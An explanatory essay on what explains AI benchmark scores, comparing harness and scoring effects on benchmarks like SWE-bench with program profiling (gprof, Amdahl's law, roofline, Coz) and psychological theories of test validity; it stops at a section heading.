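# What explains an AI benchmark score: theories of measurement compared with engineering diagnosis

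## Benchmarks, profilers and two kinds of question

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. Most current benchmarks test large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, with the right tools, carry out long jobs on a computer. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, investors and governments take the scores as evidence of what the model can do. A score records how well a system did but doesn't explain why it did that well and no better, and some researchers hold that a benchmark of capability should rest on a theory that explains this.

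Software engineers have long asked why a program runs slowly. To find out, they use a profiler, which measures how much of the running time each part of the program takes, and trace the delay to a particular piece of code. Whether AI evaluation could or should work in a similar way depends first on what a benchmark score is.

### How a score comes about

A single task or question in a benchmark is called an item. One item can contain a lot, as in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming items. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the model receives the code of a real open-source project from before its developers fixed a fault, along with the written report of that fault. The model has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Software then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, one to check that the fault is gone and the other that what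 worked before still works. The item counts as solved if all the tests pass.

A model takes a benchmark through a harness, the software around it during the test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe what a harness does in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. It assembles the text the model sees from the task description, the list of tools and the record of earlier steps. It reads the model's output as a final answer, a request to use a tool, or unusable text. It runs the tool, handles errors, shortens the record when that grows too long, and at some point stops the run. People choose how the harness does each of these things, and their choices can change the score a great deal. On SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under one harness and 55.4% under another, while the six leading models, all under the first harness, spanned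 only 4.9 points. Zhang and colleagues took these figures from a public leaderboard for a position paper, so other settings may also have differed between the runs. Still, the score plainly depends on both the model and the harness.

The results on the separate items then have to become one figure. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, break any evaluation into three operations: select the items, score the model on each, and aggregate the scores. The customary choice is to use every item, to score each one as 1 or 0, and to take the mean. With $n$ items and $u_j$ for the score on item $j$,

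$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j .$$

If the score is the share of items solved, a model that solves 350 of 500 scores 70%. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a survey of the software that runs such tests, lists other ways to aggregate results, including weighted averages, quantiles and rankings. Some of that software also uses a second model as a judge. Aggregation discards information under any of these rules. For example, two models can both score 70% without failing any of the same items.

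### From a score to a claim about capability

Saying that a system solved 70% of a benchmark's tasks reports a result, but saying that it can do software engineering makes a claim about a great many tasks that nobody ran. The broader claim is about capability, which is what a system can do across a range of tasks and conditions, as distinct from what it did on the test. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing language benchmarks, treats a capability as a construct, meaning a property that people often cannot observe directly, so that a benchmark can only gather indirect evidence of it.

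Benchmarks also do not correspond one-to-one with capabilities. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across conditions that share the same structure. By that definition, a broad knowledge benchmark may mix several capabilities, such as recalling facts about a named thing, judging plausibility and reasoning in several steps, and items from quite different benchmarks may require the same capability.

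A single result can make a test-taker look more or less capable than it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from the cognitive sciences between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion under particular constraints. A child who understands that other people can believe untrue things may still fail a false-belief test, which checks for that understanding, because the wording confused her. Similarly, a base model, a language model not yet trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format and yet assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

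Researchers can check whether a benchmark score supports the claim made from it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did this for SWE-bench Verified by testing whether a model that scores 60%, for example, would resolve 60% of real issues in open-source software. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. Most of the patches had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed a set of human patches that the projects had adopted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR corrected for this strictness by dividing acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because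 they failed to fix the fault or broke something else.

METR rightly does not claim that this result shows a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and, unlike human developers, no chance to respond to a reviewer, and better prompting might close much of the gap. The study also covers only three projects, and the newest model it tested dates from 2025. Still, passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer are different properties, and measuring the difference required separate evidence collected by hand.

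A score therefore raises three questions: how well the system did, what property the score reflects, and what produced the result. The arithmetic above is enough to answer the first, provided that the tester states the conditions. The second is harder, in part because readers interpret the same number in different ways. Zhang and colleagues point out that people use it to compare models, to track the field's progress and to decide which agent (a model together with its harness) to deploy. They consider only the last use well defined. Programmers use a profiler to answer the third question when a program is slow.

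### What makes an answer to "why" an explanation

Suppose a program takes 10 seconds to run, and an engineer profiles it and finds that one function accounts for 6 of them. If the program does one thing at a time, she can now predict the effects of changes she hasn't tried. Doubling the speed of that function would cut the total to 7 seconds, and removing it would cut the total to 4. Work on the rest of the program could never bring the total below 6.

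Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and scores 70%. Nobody can tell from the score alone why it failed the other 30. The harness may have cut off those runs at the time limit, the tasks may have required changes to several files at once that the model cannot keep consistent, or faulty tests may have rejected good answers. Doubling the time limit might raise the score a lot in the first case but would do nothing in the second.

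The engineer has an explanation, in the sense described by the philosopher Woodward (1997), and the reader of the score does not. An explanation does more than show that an outcome was to be expected. It can be used to answer "what if things had been different" questions, because it shows how the outcome would have changed under other conditions. Description alone does not do this, however accurate it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, whose entry on a species may be correct in every detail and still explain nothing that a biologist would want explained about the bird. A list of the 30 failed tasks is also only a description, although it is more informative than the average and may suggest where to look.

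The what-if test also separates relevant factors from irrelevant ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* repeats the standard example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Men who take the pills never become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, because the men would not have become pregnant without them. Similarly, a company is wrong to credit a high score to a new training method if the old method would have produced a score just as high.

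To find out what would have happened, someone usually has to make the change. An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor, with the others held fixed, to see whether the result changes. Hitchcock and Woodward add a key condition, that the change may affect the outcome only through that factor. Controlled experiments try to approximate this. Suppose a tester gives the model more time by moving it to a different harness, and the new harness also has better prompts. If the score goes up, the tester has learned that something about the new harness helps, but not whether lack of time was the obstacle.

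Explanations of this kind hold over a range of conditions. The force of a spring grows in proportion to how far it is stretched, until the spring breaks. Similarly, "more time gives a higher score" might be true up to an hour per task and false after that. A relationship that holds under a wider range of interventions lets us answer more what-if questions, and so explains more. An explanatory theory of benchmark scores is therefore an account of what produces them and how they would change if conditions changed, and we can ask of any such theory how wide a range it covers.

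Researchers can find a cause without finding the mechanism, the parts and operations inside a system that produce its output. A randomised trial, for example, can establish that a drug brings about recovery without showing how the drug works. Philosophers disagree about how much detail about the mechanism a good explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some call an account without the relevant details a mere "mechanism sketch", while others think leaving details out can be harmless or even improve an explanation. The detail needed surely depends partly on who is asking. The person who sets a model's time limit needs to know only that it ran out of time, but a researcher may want to know what the model was computing during that time.

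### Comparing like with like

The two invented cases can easily mislead, though, because one includes a diagnostic tool and the other only a test result. Computing also has benchmarks, and they do not diagnose anything either.

The best-known processor benchmarks come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit body of vendors and universities. In May 2026 it released a new collection, CPU 2026, with 52 benchmarks (SPEC, 2026). For a speed score, the tester times each program and divides the time on a fixed reference machine by the time on the machine under test. In SPEC's worked example, a program that plays Othello took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and about 2,956 on the machine under test, a ratio of 12.70. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. Nobody can tell from the 12.70 whether the speedup is due to the chip or to the compiler,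 the program that turns source code into machine instructions, which the testers supply themselves. According to SPEC, a published result is an observation of performance and is meaningful only if the tester states the conditions of observation.

Engineers use other tools, such as profilers, to find out why a benchmark gave the result it did. In *Active Benchmarking*, the performance engineer Brendan Gregg recommends running these tools while the benchmark is running, to find what limits the result. He tests whether someone has done this by asking them why the result was X and not twice X. In one of his examples, a file system test was limited by the speed of the server's processor, because the benchmark software used only one processor thread. Anyone who took the result as the file system's speed would have been wrong about what the test measured and would not have known what limited it.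 Gregg reports that when he investigated benchmark results produced without this kind of analysis, they were wrong or misleading almost every time.

Computer engineers also have to ask what a score reflects. SPEC advises analysing profile data before releasing a benchmark, to verify that it measures the intended operations and not, for example, its own setup. When CPU 2026 appeared, Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026) still had to run a separate study, *SPEC CPU2026*, on nine platforms with processors from four companies, to examine how well the new programs reflect modern workloads and bottlenecks.

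It is therefore fairer to compare AI benchmarks with speed benchmarks, and profilers with methods of diagnosing a model, such as making controlled changes to the harness or looking inside the model. AI benchmarks then look less bad than the invented cases suggest, since neither kind of score shows what caused it. But running time can be read off a clock, whereas software engineering ability is a construct, and the evidence for it is indirect. Even for speed, SPEC warns buyers that no standard benchmark can replace a test with their own application. Complaints about benchmarks do not settle whether AI has a diagnostic tool as good as a profiler.

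AI evaluation therefore faces two demands. The first is for a theory of what a benchmark measures, which would justify treating a score as evidence of some property. The second is for the cause of a particular result, meaning a factor that produced it and whose change would have altered it. Either demand can be met without the other. A tester may show by experiment that 12 of the 30 failures disappear when the time limit doubles, and still not know whether the 100 tasks measure anything worth calling software engineering. Conversely, physics explains well what a clinical thermometer measures, but a doctor who sees a reading of 39 degrees still has to find the infection.

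## How profiling finds the cause of a slow program

A profiler produces a table, called a profile, with a row for each of the program's functions. A function is a named piece of code that does one job, such as sorting a list, and functions call one another to do larger jobs. Some numbers in a profile are exact counts, and others are estimates based on assumptions that are sometimes wrong.

### Where the time goes

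While a program runs, the processor keeps track of its place in the code with an address, the program counter. A sampling profiler interrupts the program at regular intervals, reads this address, looks up which function it belongs to, and adds one to that function's tally. If 300 of 1,000 samples fall in the sorting function, sorting takes about 30% of the running time. If the samples are independent, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Sampling more often would reduce the error, but each interruption takes time, and too many would slow the program and distort the result.

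If sorting takes 30% of the time, a tally like this doesn't show which part of the program needs so much sorting. Graham, Kessler and McKusick (1982), in *gprof*, presented a profiler that could show this. It takes samples 60 times a second and also counts calls. The compiler inserts a short piece of code at the start of every function. Each time the function runs, this code identifies the caller and adds one to the count for that pair of functions.

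When the program has finished, gprof combines the two sets of data. It charges each function for the time spent in its own code, plus a share of the time of every function it called, in proportion to the number of calls:

$$T_r = S_r + \sum_{e} T_e \cdot \frac{C_{re}}{C_e}$$

Here $T_r$ is the total time charged to function $r$, $S_r$ is the time spent in $r$'s own code, $C_e$ is the total number of calls to function $e$, and $C_{re}$ is the number of those calls made by $r$.

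In an example from Graham and colleagues, a function spends 0.5 seconds in its own code. It makes one of the five calls to a second function, so gprof adds a fifth of the second function's time, or 0.5 seconds, to the first function's time. It also makes 20 of the 40 calls to a third function, which adds another 2.5 seconds. The total is 3.5 seconds, or 41.5% of the run. Two other functions call the first one, four times and six times, so gprof assigns 1.4 of the 3.5 seconds to one and 2.1 to the other.

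gprof splits a function's time among its callers by how many calls each made, which assumes that every call takes equally long. If one part of a program sorts nine tiny lists and another sorts a single enormous one, gprof assigns 90% of the sorting time to the first part, although the second caused nearly all of it. Graham, Kessler and McKusick acknowledge the flaw about 20 years later in *Retrospective* and point out that modern profilers avoid it. At each sample, these profilers record the whole chain of calls that led to the current instruction, so they can attribute the time to the callers responsible for it.

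### What a fix can gain

The engineer with the 10-second program could predict what each change would save. The general formula for such predictions is Amdahl's law. If a function takes a share $p$ of the running time and someone makes it $k$ times faster, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

If a function takes 40% of a program's running time, making it 4 times faster speeds up the whole program by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 1.43, so a run of 100 seconds becomes one of 70. Making the function infinitely fast would only raise the factor to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, because the other 60 seconds would remain.

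After the fix, the function takes 10 seconds out of 70, and something else is probably at the top of the table. Graham and colleagues therefore recommend repeatedly profiling the program and removing the worst bottleneck. They did this to gprof itself until it spent most of its time reading its data files.

The law holds only if the parts of the program run one at a time and speeding up one part doesn't change how long the others take. Many programs violate both conditions, some by a wide margin.

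### What the speed ought to be

A profile also doesn't show whether the time a function takes is reasonable. The function at the top of the table may already run as fast as the hardware allows, in which case the engineer will waste time trying to speed it up. Williams (2020), in *The Roofline Model*, warns that even an absolute speed in GFLOP/s (billions of arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part) may not be very informative alone. To interpret it, the engineer needs to know what speed to expect.

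The roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed for this purpose, supplies an expectation from two facts about the machine and one about the program. The processor has a peak rate of arithmetic. The memory can deliver only so many bytes per second, its bandwidth. The program performs some number of operations on each byte that it fetches. Whichever limit is lower applies:

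$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(\text{peak speed},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{operations per byte}).$$

On a machine with a peak of 1,000 GFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 100 GB/s, a program that does 2 operations per byte can reach at most 200 GFLOP/s, because the memory can't supply data any faster. A program running at that speed uses only a fifth of the peak, but that doesn't mean it is badly written. Faster memory or more work on each byte would help, but faster arithmetic wouldn't. Arithmetic becomes the limit only at 10 operations per byte.

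Memory bandwidth limits many real programs. Williams and colleagues report that multiplying a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector takes at most 0.25 operations per byte. One of their test machines had a peak of 74 GFLOP/s and a measured bandwidth of 16.6 GB/s, so this job could run at no more than about 4 GFLOP/s, less than 6% of the peak.

Engineers can also use the model to predict the effect of a change before running a program. AMD's Opteron X4 processor had slightly more than four times the peak speed of its predecessor, the X2, but the same peak memory bandwidth. A program with less than about 1 operation per byte should therefore gain nothing from the new chip. The model is an explanatory theory in the sense of the previous section, although a modest one, because it only sets an upper bound on speed and a program may fall well short of it.

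For programs that do fall short, Williams and colleagues add lower limits called ceilings, each of which applies when the program lacks a particular optimisation. The X2 system had a peak of 17.6 GFLOP/s. That drops to 8.8 if the program's additions and multiplications are out of balance, and to 2.2 if it also fails to carry out several operations at once. An engineer whose program does plenty of arithmetic per byte and runs just below 2.2 has good reason to suspect these two faults. She should still test for them, since another fault could produce the same speed. Williams and colleagues report that the bounds held for four numerical programs on four machines. This gives the method some support, though a bound is easier to satisfy than an exact prediction.

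### Why time spent is not yet a cause

An accurate profile can still lead an engineer to optimize the wrong code. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) describes a program that draws a loading animation while it downloads a file. The animation runs for as long as the download does, but speeding it up would not make the file arrive sooner.

Their main example is a program with two threads, streams of instructions that run at the same time. One thread takes about 6.7 seconds, the other about 6.4, and the program ends when both have finished. Eliminating the slower thread would save at most 4.5% of the running time, because the other thread would still have to finish. Eliminating the faster thread would save nothing. The profiler gprof attributes 55% of the time to the slower thread and 45% to the faster one. Applying Amdahl's law to those percentages gives the wrong prediction that eliminating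 the slower thread would more than double the program's speed.

Coz, a profiler built by Curtsinger and Berger, estimates how long a program would take if a chosen line of code ran faster. Nobody can speed up an arbitrary line on demand, so Coz slows down everything else instead. Each time the chosen line runs, Coz briefly pauses all the other threads, which makes the line faster relative to them. At the end, Coz subtracts the total length of the pauses from the running time to get the time the program would have taken if the line really had been faster. Curtsinger and Berger call this technique a virtual speed-up.

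Suppose thread A runs the same line 100 times at 10 milliseconds each, while thread B does 0.8 seconds of other work. The program takes 1 second, the time A needs. If the line were 40% faster, A would finish in 0.6 seconds, but the program would take 0.8 because B would still be running. The virtual version finds this without changing the code, by pausing B for 4 milliseconds each time A runs the line. The pauses add up to 0.4 seconds, so B finishes after 1.2 seconds, and subtracting the pauses gives 0.8.

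Pausing the other threads every time the chosen line runs would add too much overhead, so Coz samples each thread once a millisecond and pauses the others when a sample falls on that line. A pause of a quarter of the sampling interval amounts to speeding up the line by 25%. Coz chooses lines and speed-ups at random, but half of its experiments use a speed-up of zero as a baseline. The engineer marks a point in the code where a unit of work ends, such as a finished database transaction, and Coz measures how often the program passes it. Coz then produces a graph for each line that shows how much faster the program would get if that line ran faster.

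Curtsinger and Berger used these graphs to improve eight programs. Running time fell by 9% for Memcached, a caching system, by 25% for the database SQLite, and by between 3% and 68% for six programs from the PARSEC benchmark suite. Most of the changes touched fewer than 10 lines.

Curtsinger and Berger saved 25% of SQLite's running time in a test by replacing indirect calls to three tiny functions with direct calls. The conventional profiler perf attributed only 0.15% of the running time to these functions combined, so an engineer relying on it would have had little reason to examine them. If Amdahl's law applied, removing the functions completely could have saved at most 0.15%. The law's assumptions did not hold because the test had many threads writing to the database at once.

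Some of the graphs slope downwards, which means speeding up that line would slow the program down. This happens when threads compete for something only one can use at a time, and a faster line makes them compete more often. Two of the PARSEC programs had this problem in the code that makes threads wait for each other. Replacing that code with a standard version cut their running times by 37.5% and 68.4%.

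These results all come from the tool's inventors, who could compare a prediction with the outcome in only two of the eight cases. Both predictions were close, at 21.4% against an observed 21.2% and 9% against an observed 8.95%. Coz also shows only where a program is slow, so a person still has to work out why. In one program it pointed to a loop that searches a hash table, a structure that spreads data over many buckets so that each search is short. The researchers guessed that the table was too small and enlarged it, but this had no effect. They then discovered that a faulty formula was putting all the data into 2.3% of the buckets.

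### When the measurement is wrong

The measurements so far have been sound, but *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) showed how easily measurements go wrong. Its example was the seemingly simple question of whether a compiler's O3 setting, which applies more optimisations than O2, makes programs faster.

The researchers varied the link order, which is the order in which a program's compiled pieces go into the finished file. They also varied the size of the environment, a block of text settings that the operating system passes to every program. Neither changes what the program does, so neither should matter. But on the perlbench benchmark, the speed under O3 relative to O2 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10 over 33 link orders. On lbm, changing only the size of the environment made that ratio range from 0.88 to 1.09. A researcher could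 therefore honestly report that O3 helps or that it hurts, depending on a setting she had never thought about.

Repeating the measurement would not have shown her the error. The result was reliable, meaning that runs with the same setup agreed closely, but it was still the wrong answer to the question. An AI tester who runs a model many times in a single harness risks the same mistake.

Mytkowicz and colleagues suspected that a larger environment moves the program's working data to a different place in memory, where it fits the hardware better or worse. To test this, they fixed the data's starting position and varied the environment again. The effect disappeared for every benchmark except perlbench, which copies the environment into a second region of memory. When they fixed the position of that region too, most of the remaining effect disappeared.

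They also tested measuring under many randomly varied setups and comparing the averages, a cure that does not require knowing the cause. Over 484 setups, O3 made perlbench faster by a factor of 1.007 ± 0.003. So the true benefit was under 1%, while a single setup could have shown a gain or loss of several per cent. In 88 recent papers with experimental evaluations, the median reported speed-up was 10%, and none dealt adequately with this kind of bias.

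Profilers can also be wrong about where the time goes. In 2010 Mytkowicz and colleagues tested four profilers for the programming language Java. *Don't Trust Your Profiler* (2023) recounts that the four gave different results for which method (Java's word for a function) took the most time, so at least some had to be wrong. Manson (2010) explains much of the problem. Most standard Java profilers can take a sample only at a safe point, where the Java system can safely stop the program. If the compiler leaves a busy loop without safe points, the loop never appears in the profile, however much time it takes. The profiler is also part of the running system and influences where the compiler puts the safe points, so different profilers sample the program at different places.

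Pendleton (2010), in *Improving accuracy of Java profilers*, recalls that for several years he repeatedly improved the code his profilers pointed to and saw no effect, while changes that should have been useless according to the profilers sometimes helped a great deal. Newer tools avoid the safe-point problem, but *Don't Trust Your Profiler* found that they still often identify different methods as the hottest.

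Mytkowicz and colleagues, as Curtsinger and Berger note, used deliberate delays to tell which profiles were wrong without knowing the true one. If a researcher slows a method down, it takes up more of the running time, and a correct profile shows the increase. A profile is wrong if it stays the same or attributes the extra time to another method.

A crude delay may change how the compiler treats the rest of the program, so the researcher would be profiling a different program. To avoid this, Burchell and Marr (2025), in *Divining Profiler Accuracy*, add the delay at the level of machine instructions, after the compiler has made its decisions. They found large differences in accuracy between profilers. To choose which instruction to waste time with, Burchell and Marr (2025) tried six in a separate study, *Evaluating Candidate Instructions for Reliable Program Slowdown at the Compiler Level*.

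### Two senses of "known cause"

When engineers say they traced a slowdown to a known cause, they usually mean one from a familiar list, such as waiting for memory, threads competing for a lock, or searching a badly organised table. They diagnose the problem by finding out which cause applies. The ceilings of the roofline model are one such list. Diagnosis can fail if the real cause isn't on the list. For example, none of those 88 papers considered the size of the environment.

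A researcher who plants a delay in a program knows the cause in a much stronger sense, because she put it there. She learns whether her tool can find a cause of that kind, but nothing new about the program. Researchers who study the inside of AI models plant causes for the same reason. The two senses of knowing a cause are easy to confuse, which can make the tool seem better than it is. A profiler that finds every planted delay has passed a good test, but the slowdowns engineers encounter in practice may look nothing like the planted ones.

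### Catching an error with a theory

A bad measurement can also be caught without planting a cause. In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu, in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, examined a popular table of performance figures for quick estimates. The table listed 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) as the latency of a random read from main memory, meaning the time one read takes from start to finish. Luu's friend Jamie Brandon, who works on databases, thought it should be around 100 nanoseconds.

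Brandon then looked at the benchmark's code, which reads from many random places in memory and divides the total time by the number of reads. This gives the latency only if each read waits for the one before it, and nothing in the loop makes it wait. A modern processor can start several reads before the first one finishes. With five under way at once, each taking 100 nanoseconds, the calculated average would be 20 nanoseconds. To measure latency, the loop would have to make each read depend on the result of the previous one.

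The clock was fine, and rerunning the benchmark would presumably have given about 20 again. A profiler would not have helped either, since it would have correctly shown that the program spent its time reading memory. Brandon caught the error because he knew roughly what the answer should be and how a processor handles reads.

Luu found another error in the same table, though he says he knows very little about disks. The table listed a speed of 8 GiB per second for reading a file sequentially from solid-state disks. Luu looked up the machine on which the test had run. According to Google, which rents it out, its eight disks together can deliver at most 5,000 MiB per second, or about 4.9 GiB. The listed speed was too high because the code read the same 1 GiB file over and over, so after the first pass the data came from a copy in memory.

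Luu concludes that anyone who wants to predict the effect of a change should understand the mechanisms involved rather than rely on memorised numbers. Luu also criticises two AI coding benchmarks in the same post.

### What profiling depends on

Profiling works well partly because running time adds up. In a program that does one thing at a time, the times of the functions sum to the total, so a profiler can measure how many of the 10 seconds went on sorting. This is less useful when a program runs several threads at once. The two threads in Curtsinger and Berger's example did about 13 seconds of work in less than 7 seconds of elapsed time, so a function's share of the 13 seconds is a poor guide to its effect on the 7. An AI benchmark score also adds up, but over the test items, so it provides no way to credit one part of the model with 20% of a solved item.

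It also helps a great deal that people designed and named the parts of the program. An engineer who sees `hashtable_search` near the top of a profile knows what that code is for and where to change it. Sometimes the functions do not match the operations an engineer wants to understand, and Graham and colleagues built gprof because this had happened in their own programs. When they profiled the core of the Unix operating system, its major subsystems called one another in circles, and gprof could not give a useful time for the networking code until they left a few rarely used calls out of the analysis. They could do that because they knew what networking was and which functions belonged to it.

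Interventions are also easy to make. An engineer can change three lines, run the program again and undo the change exactly if it didn't work. Coz performs its experiments while the program runs, and adds less than a fifth to the running time on average. Mytkowicz and colleagues ran each of their benchmarks 5,940 times, and even the slowest took only 12 days.

Finally, engineers have a model of the hardware that predicts the result. The roofline's peak speed and bandwidth come from specifications and separate tests, not from the program under investigation, so a gap between predicted and measured speed can reveal a problem. Where engineers lack such a model, diagnosis can stall even in computing. Mytkowicz and colleagues traced one effect of link order on a simulated processor, whose source code they could read. A program ran faster when its busiest loop fitted into a single line of the cache,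 the processor's small, fast memory. Intel's Core 2, a real processor, has a feature that might well behave the same way. The researchers could not confirm this explanation because Intel does not publish the processor's full design and provides no way to measure the feature directly or turn it off.

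## What it means for a test to measure something

Nobody doubts that a profiler measures time, even when it attributes that time to the wrong function. Psychologists, however, have argued for decades about what it takes for a test of reasoning, reading or anxiety to measure anything. Some AI researchers have borrowed the term "construct" from that argument.

### Repeatable and wrong

Suppose a school tests intelligence by measuring its pupils' hair. Two teachers with tape measures would agree to within a few millimetres, and would agree again the next day. The test is highly reliable, but it is worthless as a test of intelligence. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a score. These scores are good measurements of hair length, but nothing supports interpreting them as measurements of intelligence.

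If many pupils get answers wrong on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score may reflect poor reading rather than poor mathematics. Testing them again won't reveal this, because the same pupils will misread the questions again.

Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) complains that researchers often confuse the two properties, although reliability is necessary for validity and not sufficient. In the standard theory of test scores, if $r_{XX}$ is the correlation between two sittings of test $X$, the correlation of $X$ with any other property $Y$ has an upper limit:

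$$|r_{XY}| \le \sqrt{r_{XX}}.$$

A test with a reliability of 0.64 can therefore correlate at most 0.8 with what it is meant to measure. Reliability sets no minimum for this correlation, so even a test with a reliability of 1 may have a correlation of 0, as the hair test presumably does.

Raising a test's reliability can even make the test worse. A mathematics test of 20 nearly identical questions about fractions would give very consistent results, but it would be a worse test of mathematics than a varied one.

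### A network of laws

The simplest way to check a test is to compare it with a criterion, an independent measure of what the tester cares about. For example, a college can compare entrance scores with later grades. Another way is to define the full range of relevant tasks, such as all the words on a spelling list, and draw the test items from it. Neither works for anxiety, because no existing measure is good enough to be the criterion and nobody can list every situation in which anxiety might show.

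*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume to be reflected in test performance. Researchers specify a construct by stating the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Together these laws form a "nomological network". At least some of them must involve observations for the construct to have a place in science. To validate a test, researchers assume that it measures the construct, derive predictions from the network and check them.

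In an invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough if the tester claims only that the test predicts sweating. If she claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic may suggest that it measures academic ambition instead. She then finds that scores correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense the test-takers are and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Only the anxiety theory accounts for this pattern.

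Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough limits on how much of the variation in test scores is due to the construct. Suppose a theory treats creativity as independent of knowledge, but scores on a creativity test correlate 0.40 with scores on a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, that suggests creativity accounts for at least 36% of the reliable variation. Its share would then be between 36% and 84%.

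Psychology has few laws to build a network from. Cronbach and Meehl admit that the existing networks are vague, and that nobody will know precisely what anxiety is before finding all the laws that involve it. When two tests don't correlate as predicted, either test or the theory may be wrong, and the correlation alone cannot show which. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that so few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 recommendations that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

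Cronbach and Meehl's best defence is the history of temperature. People first judged heat by touch. The height of a column of mercury agreed roughly with touch but gave more regular results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a substance. Much later, physicists worked out why mercury expands when heated. By then people trusted thermometers over touch, even though touch had been the original criterion. This is a good argument for starting with a vague network, but not for keeping one, because nearly any test will pass if a theory predicts only that several desirable traits will correlate somewhat.

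### An argument about use

Psychologists used to sort validity into three kinds: content, criterion and construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick called this view fragmented and incomplete. He proposed a single concept that covers what a score means and the values and social consequences involved in acting on it. On this account, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the scores rather than to the test itself.

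Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned this idea into a procedure. The tester writes out the reasoning from a person's answers to a decision, then looks for evidence for each step, especially the doubtful ones. Suppose a hospital hires interpreters based on a written translation test. The hospital assumes that the graders marked the answers properly, that an applicant who does well on these ten passages would do well on others like them, that skill on paper carries over to conversation with a patient, and that rejecting everyone below 60 marks is good policy. Perfect agreement among the graders supports only the first of these assumptions. The same scores might be a good basis for hiring someone to translate leaflets. METR's maintainers were checking a step of this kind when they reviewed patches that had already passed the automated tests.

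Critics object that this approach confuses whether a test measures something with whether anyone has argued well for using it. A thermometer measures temperature even if its owner can't justify using it, and even if a hospital uses the readings to turn sick people away. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh argue in *Validity and Truth* that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute.

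Followers of Messick and Kane can reply that the hospital needs to know more than this, because the translation test may measure written translation and still lead to bad hiring. Much of this disagreement is about what "validity" should mean. But a test's consequences can also be evidence about what it measures. If the test rejects nearly all the applicants from one region, someone should check whether the graders are marking down a dialect.

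### An attribute that causes the scores

The same three psychologists, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gave their own definition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the results. The hair test fails because becoming more intelligent does not make anyone's hair grow. It would still fail if the most intelligent pupils in the school happened to have the longest hair, since a correlation is not enough.

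This definition may be too easy to satisfy. On a mathematics test with wordy questions, differences in reading ability cause differences in scores. Taken literally, the definition makes this a valid reading test, and perhaps a valid eyesight test too. A defender can reply that a proper theory of the test would describe how each attribute affects the answers, and so show that the score reflects a mixture. That seems right, but the theory would also have to include how much each attribute contributes, which the two conditions don't specify.

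Others doubt that anyone can establish what causes a test score. Kane has resisted causal theories of test scores partly because causal inference is so difficult. But a definition of validity only has to state what would make a test valid, and finding out whether a given test meets that definition is a separate task. It is also reasonable to require that the attribute exist, since anyone who claims to measure mathematical reasoning already assumes it does.

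A cause of this kind may not be a mechanism in anybody's head. Test-makers often represent an ability as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity inferred from the pattern of many observed scores. Suppose one person solves puzzles by picturing the shapes and another by reasoning in words. A single scale of ability may rank the two correctly even though they use different processes. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a latent variable can explain differences between people without explaining how any one person arrives at an answer. To draw conclusions about how a person arrives at an answer, researchers have to include that person's processes in the model.

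### What produces the answers

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson named two kinds of evidence about what a test measures, construct representation and nomothetic span. *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, her later chapter on computer programs that write test items, explains the distinction. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer the items. Nomothetic span concerns what the scores correlate with, such as school grades or other tests. The distinction resembles the one between a system's mechanism and its output.

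A researcher studies nomothetic span by giving the finished test to many people and comparing their scores with other facts about them. She studies construct representation by changing features of the items and observing which changes make them harder. This second method can guide the design of a test, whereas correlations are available only after the test exists. Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended watching people work through the items, but most of their methods concern correlations.

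### Puzzles with a theory

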